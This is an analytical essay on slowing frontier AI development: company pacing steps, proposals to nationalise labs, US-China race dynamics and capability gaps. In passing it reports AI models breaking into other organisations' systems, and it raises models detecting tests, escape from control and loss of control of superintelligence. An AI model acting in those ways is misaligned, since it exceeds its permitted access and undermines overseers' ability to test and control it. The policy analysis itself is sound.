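Self-policing depends heavily on executives who listen. The same day, while Altman was presenting OpenAI's new products, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. An internal team of the kind the accord describes would not have helped if managers ignored it. The board committee might have helped if the warnings reached it.

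### What the companies did alone

Anthropic has gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work and announced several further steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.
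- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The delay to pretraining may gain very little time, though it sounds like the largest of these. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

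Part of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use what its researchers have learned by then. A delay at Anthropic also doesn't stop another lab from getting there first. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain inputs, but the effect would still be short even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five.

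The 14-day wait targets the process that Amodei fears most, in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a new model let researchers work 20% faster than the old one did, two weeks of work with the old model would take a little under 12 days with the new one. By this rough calculation, the wait would set a lab back a little over two days per model, or about nine days a year if it produced four such models. The delay grows as models get better at research, which is also when slowing down matters more.

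Days of delay do not capture the full value of these steps, because six weeks of better security might prevent a theft or an escape without delaying any dangerous capability. The wait also gives staff and evaluators two weeks to find problems in a model before it starts helping to build its successor. They may miss problems if they cannot test the model well, and testing is harder when a model detects that it is being tested.

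OpenAI's clearest steps were promising to admit evaluators, delaying Astra and putting off its share offering. These steps affect who sees inside the company, when it releases a model and who owns its shares, but none of them sets a speed for training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still lists OpenAI as another company that wants to pace AI development.

Amodei's November essay also moved the request from companies to Congress. He asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness. This weakens the suspicion that he wants regulation to protect his company, since a company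 seeking that would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

### Too little, or too convenient?

Dave Karpf, who has long criticised technology executives' manifestos, accepts Amodei's account of the problem but thinks he is the wrong person to solve it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was telling prospective investors about a $30 trillion market. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share offering.

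Karpf also objects to the comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside banks alongside employees. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can only report what it finds. This is a sound objection to replacing regulation with evaluators, but a weaker one to using evaluators as a first step, because a regulator will also need people who understand a lab from inside. Public reports would also let rivals see whether a lab was keeping its word, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests could hold two firms back without any fine.

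The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. A leading company gains from a freeze, and the share offering went ahead in November. But Anthropic delayed its own training without any promise that rivals would do the same, which a company interested only in keeping its lead would avoid. The delay is weaker evidence against the charge than a longer one would be, since the AI Futures Project estimates that it set Anthropic back by perhaps three days.

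The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) was blunter, calling Amodei possibly the most annoying chief executive in the country. A Republican senator who supported pacing would be siding with a man whom the president and part of the conservative press had attacked.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers even the standards Anthropic sets as an example "still woefully inadequate". He thinks a company that races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race on safety makes its rivals compete on both. He agrees with Amodei on liability and on leaving states free to pass stricter laws. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

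Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that coordination between companies and governments across countries is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres need. A state could do either without a treaty, using the power it already has over its own companies, though a government afraid of China would have the same reason to refuse these measures.

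### Which obstacle stopped which step

By early December, each part of Amodei's plan had got a different distance.

| Step | What had happened | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Working inside Anthropic; promised by OpenAI; weaker audits under the accord | The US government had not required them |
| Coordination among democracies | Six American companies agreed to meet about standards, with no limit on pace | The US government's choice |
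| Coordination with authoritarian governments | An incident channel and a pledge about military decisions | The US government's choice first, then distrust on both sides |

Admitting evaluators was the easiest step because a company can do it without giving up much speed or asking for anyone's consent. Competition did not prevent Anthropic from doing it, but it may still determine whether other labs do the same, since evaluators might report something embarrassing and a lab that refused them would keep its secrets.

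Competition did more to limit the companies' own slowdowns. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". A lab that waits alone risks both, which helps explain why Anthropic chose a six-week slowdown even though Amodei, its chief executive, thought a year or two could make a great difference.

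The second step failed mainly because of the US government. The heads of the leading labs were willing to talk about limits, but the government declined to give them legal protection, impose limits itself or put any in the accord. Officials mostly blamed China, but Sacks's reply and the antitrust officials' suspicion of the labs did not depend on China, so a government less worried about China might still have refused. The labs might also have disagreed once they had to set a specific number, but the government's refusal left that untested.

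On the third step, the United States and China did distrust each other, but that distrust was barely tested. Trump had told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead, so Xi arrived in Washington with little reason to expect an offer to slow down. No public evidence shows how he would have responded to one. The reported results of the summit do not limit what either country may build. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Coxon said he hoped that researchers in China would reach the same conclusion as he had, and that slowing down together should then be easy. That is optimistic, because it is hard to check what a data centre is computing.

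## Would one government programme end the race or move it up a level?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs asked for help slowing down, and the US government declined. Some people think the government should go further and take charge of the labs. If companies can't be careful while they compete, the state could license them, own part of them or merge them into one programme. Hobbes proposed much the same remedy for quarrelling individuals, and it could well end the race among American labs. But the programme would belong to a state with no common authority above it, and China would have to decide how to respond.

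### From licences to a takeover

The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will tighten its control in stages: compulsory reporting, then permits for large training runs, then secure facilities for some models and priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Proposals already exist for each degree of control.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up mandatory tests for the most powerful AI systems, and developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) describes the bill as requiring the department's approval, which would make it a licensing law. The bill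 also tells the department to develop options for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. These include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" (congress.wiki). Legisletter records no progress after the bill went to committee.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific research. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and federal funding exceeds $5 billion, according to Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026). Officials compare the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the projects are in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and universities lead 168 of them while companies lead only 19. The mission uses AI for science and leaves AI companies to compete as before.

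In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of companies such as OpenAI through a tax paid in shares. He argued that AI companies had built their models from everyone's books, songs and code without permission, Fortune reported. Trump preferred something smaller, which he called "almost a partnership with the American public", and OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Masnick, 2026). Former AI czar David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026).

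The commentary *Wind of change* points out that a donated stake would come without board seats or votes, so it would give the government no power to slow a company down. It could even make officials more eager for speed, because the public's shares would gain value as the company grew.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes nationalising the two companies if investors abandon them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, calls for seizing them without waiting for that and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". The US Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes, and Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Nationalising the companies after investors had abandoned them would therefore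 be much cheaper than seizing them while they are still valued that highly.

**A single classified programme.** In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe seven ways to make such a project safer. The government could prevent anyone else from training a frontier model without seizing any company, if its project took up nearly all the computing power that such training requires.

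Of these proposals, the government has adopted only the Genesis Mission. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

### What a merger would fix

In the two-firm example, two careful firms can expect a combined 100, and two fast firms a combined 64. A single owner would therefore make both firms careful, without a regulator having to fine anyone. The same reasoning applies to a government that owned every American lab, as long as it had no foreign rival.

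A single programme might also keep its secrets better, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. RAND has found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a single programme would also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

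The programme could also pool the country's chips. Forethought argues that pooling might reduce racing with China, even though it would speed up American AI, because a longer lead would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader far ahead gains little by cutting safety, which supports the idea.

Only the pooling needs a merger. A large enough fine would also make separate labs careful, and the government could require or provide strong security at each one. Competing labs also have some reason to expose one another's failures, and a single programme would remove that incentive.

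Adam Thierer, writing for the free-market think tank R Street, objects that a merger would stifle innovation and encourage cronyism. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that bureaucracies protect existing ways of working. A bureaucracy that slowed only the American programme would shorten the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work, even if the delay appealed to people who want AI to develop more slowly.

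### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a national programme usually say that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind that argument and show where they lead. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. They also assume that states are rational, understand this and care most about survival. Anyone who believes both, they argue, should expect a race to bring three dangers:

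1. **A preventive attack.** A superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear weapons would threaten China's survival. China would then have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.
2. **Loss of control.** A system strong enough to defeat any army would be a disaster if it escaped control. It could gain such an advantage only by improving so fast that nobody else kept up, which would also leave little time to learn how to control it.
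3. **Concentrated power at home.** Whoever controlled the system could overpower Americans as well as foreigners. A race would also require haste and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how it was built.

Katzke and Futerman reject three reasons why the American programme might not provoke a Chinese attack: China might not understand the stakes, might not know how far the programme had got, or might expect to win. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to hurry. The programme would be hard to hide because it would need so much power and so many chips and people. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying would not solve the problem either, because the American lead would vanish if China could steal the results, and China would have more reason to attack if it could not.

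Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race but doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and nuclear states rarely risk war over activity that looks harmless. They note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, so a visible surge in a rival's AI could make a state more willing to attack. A preventive attack is therefore a danger late in a race but an unlikely response to the announcement of a national programme.

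The argument about loss of control holds up better. Even if a fast-improving system were no harder to control, losing control of it would do more harm. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could also pull ahead gradually, but think that rivals would notice and copy the technology or interfere.

The argument about power at home doesn't explain why many countries remain democracies even though their armies could overpower civilians. Part of the reason is that soldiers can refuse illegal orders. An AI system might obey anyone who controlled it, so the danger is greater, but it depends on the programme's design. Several institutions could each hold a veto, for example, though Forethought doubts that such checks would survive once the programme had enough power to ignore them.

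The trap also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. A government that wants AI for economic growth or cyberdefence can race without contradicting itself, because it doesn't need to believe such an advantage is possible. If Fearon is right that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence, the main reasons to start a crash programme and to attack one are both weaker.

### Would a state cheat if its rival did not?

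Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Gan models a joint pause as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating even if its rival is honest. The table compares what one state receives in each dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's table mistakenly swaps the two middle figures, so the figures here follow their explanation.

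| What the two states do | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| This state races, its rival holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| This state holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so rough inspections are good enough. But the value of 10 they give mutual restraint is only illustrative, and if it were 3, the threshold would rise to 50%. In Gan's model, trust is never enough, so a pause needs inspections that deter cheating.

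The two models differ on whether winning alone is worth much. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would still face war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. A leader who expected to control the system might see the end of democracy as a benefit, and then the prisoner's dilemma would describe that leader's choice better.

Katzke and Futerman also work through a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it counts the two outcomes as equally bad, it should build. But if building also brings a 15% chance of war, the chance of losing control or going to war is about 24%, so it should hold back. Even without the risk of war, an agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would make restraint the better choice.

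Such an agreement would need inspectors who could recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman thought one would stand out from civilian AI, a view that was more plausible in 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence are commercial labs, whose models also write software and answer customers' questions. In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) agrees that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation, but those risks don't make a violation easier to spot.

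### Fewer racing companies or more racing states?

*Should we nationalize AI development* is a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. One contributor proposed that the government ban private companies from building very large models and hire their staff into a single federal agency. With fewer competitors, the agency could spend more of its effort on safety.

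Another contributor replied that this could increase spending on AI and racing between nations, which might turn violent. The contributor added that officials knew and cared less about extinction risks than the leading labs did. The proposer answered that the United States could present the agency as a project for all humanity. The reply was that Washington's most prominent message on AI concerned its lead over China. Two countries building AI superweapons might also sabotage each other, as the United States and Israel have sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

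The objection about money has weakened since then, because private labs now spend so much. Anthropic has committed to $70 billion of computing in a year, while AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's money. The objection about hostility has strengthened, because Trump answered a call to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins".

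The risk of disaster depends heavily on what the government does with the merged programme, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two American labs and one Chinese programme are all going fast, and each adds a 20% risk of disaster, as in the earlier example.

| | Risk from China's programme | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two American labs, both fast | 20% | 49% |
| One American programme, fast | 20% | 36% |
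| One American programme, fast, and China hurries more | 36% | 49% |
| One American programme, careful | 20% | 20% |
| One American programme, careful, and China hurries more | 36% | 36% |

A merger that keeps the American pace has no benefit if China's risk rises from 20% to 36%. A merger that makes the Americans careful still helps unless China's risk rises to 49%. But if China had been careful and an American crash programme made it hurry, the total risk would stay at 36%. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so provoking it would be a serious drawback.

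No one has measured how strongly China would react to a merger. In Gan's model the foreign rival races from the start, so a merger cannot provoke it into racing. The post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites the Soviet response to the Manhattan Project as a warning. But the Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already regard American labs as part of the national-security system, so a formal merger might alarm them less than Americans expect. It also lists an American breakthrough among the things that could lead Beijing to take over its own labs, though it adds that a takeover could drive away their best researchers.

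Forethought's best guess is that a single Western programme would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this. The calculation supports a narrower objection: a government that intends to slow down can limit separate labs by law, and if it doesn't intend to slow down, merging them would give it a faster programme.

### A programme owned by several countries

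Several countries could build AGI together, so that no single government controlled it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It warns that decisions affecting all humanity would lack legitimacy if a single company or country made them.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations.

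The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Members would vote in proportion to their shares. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, including how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds.

The project would therefore be a common power over companies, and its power over its other members would be largely American. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself. It could not pass major decisions alone, but with the support of every other founder it would have 67% of the vote, just enough to pass them.

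The allies' real protection would be physical. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the members would split the encrypted model weights among them, and every founder's leaders could use kill switches in the data centres. These switches are the closest thing in the plan to the force that Hobbes thought agreements needed. According to the draft, Washington might refuse them, in which case each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

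China could join, but even if it bought every share on sale, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision. If it refused and trained large models anyway, members would cut it off from AI trade. To Beijing, this would look much like an American programme with more money and safer supplies of chips. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives may solve more of the safety problem than he first thought.

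Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Hobbes thought people owed the same obedience to a sovereign who took power by force as to one they had agreed to. But few governments outside the project would accept its rule, so they would have reason to stop it early. A project could put the United States and China under one authority by consent only if China were a founder with a real veto. The two governments would then have to trust each other with their best models, which would take more trust than a treaty limiting training.

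## Do rival companies or rival states set the pace?

A single American programme would end the rivalry among American labs but not the rivalry with China, so its value depends on which rivalry makes the labs hurry. Writers on the race give three different answers.

Some think AI companies are racing each other and using China as an excuse. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that industry leaders talk about beating China when they want to avoid regulation, but sell China their best technology when that pays better. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that China would race on to victory if America slowed down.

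Others think rivalry between states sets the pace, and that companies would slow down if governments agreed to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view when he said Americans can't pause because the Chinese won't. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) takes a milder position, making an American slowdown depend on restraint by China in return.

Dario Amodei thinks both rivalries matter. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three steps of September 2026, which deal first with companies and then with authoritarian governments. The two rivalries could also intensify each other. If companies cite China to get lighter rules, the faster development that follows could alarm Beijing, and Beijing's response would give the companies a stronger argument.

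| | Companies set the pace | States set the pace | Each speeds up the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is closest to the leading American lab? | Another American lab | A Chinese lab | Either |
| What follows a Chinese breakthrough? | Little change in American spending or releases | More spending and earlier releases | Companies use it to ask for help and lighter rules |
| Who pays for frontier models? | Private investors | Increasingly, the government | Private investors, with the government's help |
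| What would slowing down at home cost? | Little of the lead over China | Most or all of it | It depends how much China learns from American labs |

### How close are the rivals?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test, it estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% and how sharply scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the single number that best fits all its results, so it can compare models run on different tests.

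The two leading American labs are level on this index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with about 169 points, and Google was three points behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Eight days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) listed OpenAI's new model beside it at the top.

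The autumn of 2025 looked much the same. These dates and scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 November 2025 | 150.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 152.0 |

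Three American companies released their best models within twelve days. The margins of error for their scores overlap, while DeepSeek's lies entirely below Google's.

Several groups, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have measured in months how far Chinese AI models lag behind the American frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), does the same. Most of these measurements count the time since the American frontier reached the Chinese model's current level.

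| Measured by | Model | Behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | 4 months (8 points) on average |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

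Many headlines give a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3% in the autumn, down from 15% early in the year, and that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On another popular index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when it came out. That index gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding tasks, which Chinese labs are good at, and caps scores at 100, which makes the best models' scores closer together.

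Governments care most about abilities such as hacking, where K3 was far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3, given 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

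Measuring the gap by looking backwards also understates how long catching up takes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by scaling01's trend lines Chinese models would reach its score around March 2027, 11 months later. By the usual backward-looking measure, K3 was only about five months behind. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls could widen the gap to nine months.

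Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, are about a week apart, while the nearest Chinese lab is several months behind them. If Anthropic held back a finished model for a month, it would risk losing first place to OpenAI long before Moonshot could catch up. This is the most direct evidence that rival companies set the pace.

It is weaker for Google. Its October score was 8 points below Anthropic's November record, the same as the average gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among three companies and the Chinese industry as dozens of firms that compete as hard with one another as with foreigners. An American lab that falls behind the frontier can end up level with several of those firms.

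The comparison is also limited to released models, while labs use stronger ones in-house. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A Chinese lab can also be an ordinary commercial rival. K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in one popular test of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). An American executive who cuts prices or hurries a release because of K3 is responding to a competitor, and would do the same if K3 came from Canada. A government may fear a rival that is seven months behind even if no lab does, so the gaps explain the labs' hurry better than they explain Washington's refusal to slow them.

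### What changed after R1 and K3?

If fear of China sets the pace, American companies should have sped up when Chinese models surprised them, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025 and Kimi K3 did in July 2026.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, about three points below the model OpenAI had released a month earlier. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, as Gul recalls, largely because investors thought that labs might need fewer expensive chips. The companies did not cut their spending plans. Neither Microsoft's plan nor OpenAI's could have been a response to R1, because Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres that financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre venture they valued at up to $500 billion, the day after R1 came out.

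Sam Altman publicly called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but a month before R1 came out, Altman had already promised it for about the end of January.

Capability growth did not speed up in early 2025 either. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose at a steady 14 points a year after September 2024. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and its o3 in April 2025, it rose by 4.4 points, a rate of about 13 points a year.

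Private investment in American AI grew after R1, from more than $109 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). Some of the increase may have been a delayed response to DeepSeek. But the labs' revenue was also growing fast, so investors would have had reason to pay for more computing power anyway.

A surprise from another American company seems to have had at least as much effect. After Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1. It said it had been working on the model for months, so Google's lead may have affected the release date more than the model itself.

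R1 had a clearer effect on what companies published and what they asked for. In August 2025, as Chinese open models were spreading quickly, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, one of its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI also cited DeepSeek's success in asking Washington for relief from state laws, and Anthropic cited it in asking for stricter chip controls. This fits the idea that the two rivalries intensify each other, since a Chinese advance made American companies' requests sound more urgent.

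American labs were already releasing models quickly when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes some American companies as scrambling to fight back. Yet within two months OpenAI had delayed its next model to strengthen its safeguards, and the heads of three American labs were asking for a slower pace. The timing of that request would be odd if the gap with Chinese labs set their pace.

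American AI did improve faster after K3. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, and GPT-6 Astra apparently did too. But K3 probably didn't cause this, since the analyst scaling01 thought in July that OpenAI had presumably already finished training GPT-6. Amodei attributes the faster progress to AI having begun to do much more of the work of building AI. The analyst also suggests that K3 looked closer to the best American models than it was because American labs were holding back their strongest ones, unsure what Washington would allow after the June order against Anthropic. If so, the American government affected the timing of releases that summer more than the Chinese government did.

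Two episodes are too few to settle the matter. Companies plan large training runs and data centres many months ahead, so a reaction could take a year to appear, and by then it would be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The evidence rules out a sudden jump after R1 but not a slower change.

### Whose money pays for the race?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 80 times what the American government spent on non-military AI research in that fiscal year. Adding the Pentagon's contracts with four labs to the government's total hardly changes the ratio.

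The bureau that polices chip exports has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts think is too little to stop smuggling. Alexander compares this with the offer of up to $1 billion that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly made to hire a single researcher before OpenAI could. That offer was up to twenty times what the government spends each year on keeping the most important equipment from China.

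Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Alexander cites projections by the think tank IFP that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with the usual smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of a good enough chip. He points out that David Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race while also working to loosen the chip controls. An official who put beating China first would be expected to keep those controls tight. Sacks argues that selling American chips abroad helps America, and the administration tightened the controls again in November 2026, so the charge that officials use China as an excuse fits some of them at some times.

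These figures show who pays for frontier models and chooses what to build. They are a poor measure of government influence, because Washington's most valuable help to the labs costs it almost nothing. It keeps chips from their Chinese competitors, speeds up permits and declines to pass a law on the pace of development. Investors might also have put in less if they had expected such a law, so some of the $285.9 billion may depend on the government's fear of China.

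### What would care cost?

Alexander estimated how much safety rules like California's SB 53 would shrink the American lead in AI. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that similar testing would cost a large company $25 million and that a big training run would cost at least $25 billion. Testing would then add about a thousandth to the cost of the run. People at the labs told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for likely later rules, such as outside audits and chip tracking.

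He estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. A 2% cost from the rules would cut the advantage to about 9.8 times. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

The measured gap is shorter than the one to two years Alexander expected, so some of America's advantage is evidently lost or has less effect than he thought. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. With that ratio and a lead of seven months, the same calculation gives a loss of about two days. Even if Alexander were wrong by a factor of ten, rules like SB 53 would shorten the lead by less than a month. Delay may matter more than money, since scaling01 thinks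 American labs' more thorough safety testing could already hold back their releases by about a month compared with Chinese labs.

This estimate says nothing about a real slowdown. Amodei has suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay:

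| Length of the wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume that labs wait throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, when a lost week matters much more than it does today.

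A lead of four to eight months is several times longer than Anthropic's 14 days, but a wait of 60 to 90 days might use up between a quarter and all of it. The lead would shrink less if Chinese labs slowed down too, which they might, because some of their progress comes from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers or judgements of a stronger one, and Anthropic says it has traced such attempts to Chinese labs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so far behind on hacking.

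Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He says the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so reducing the risk that much would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

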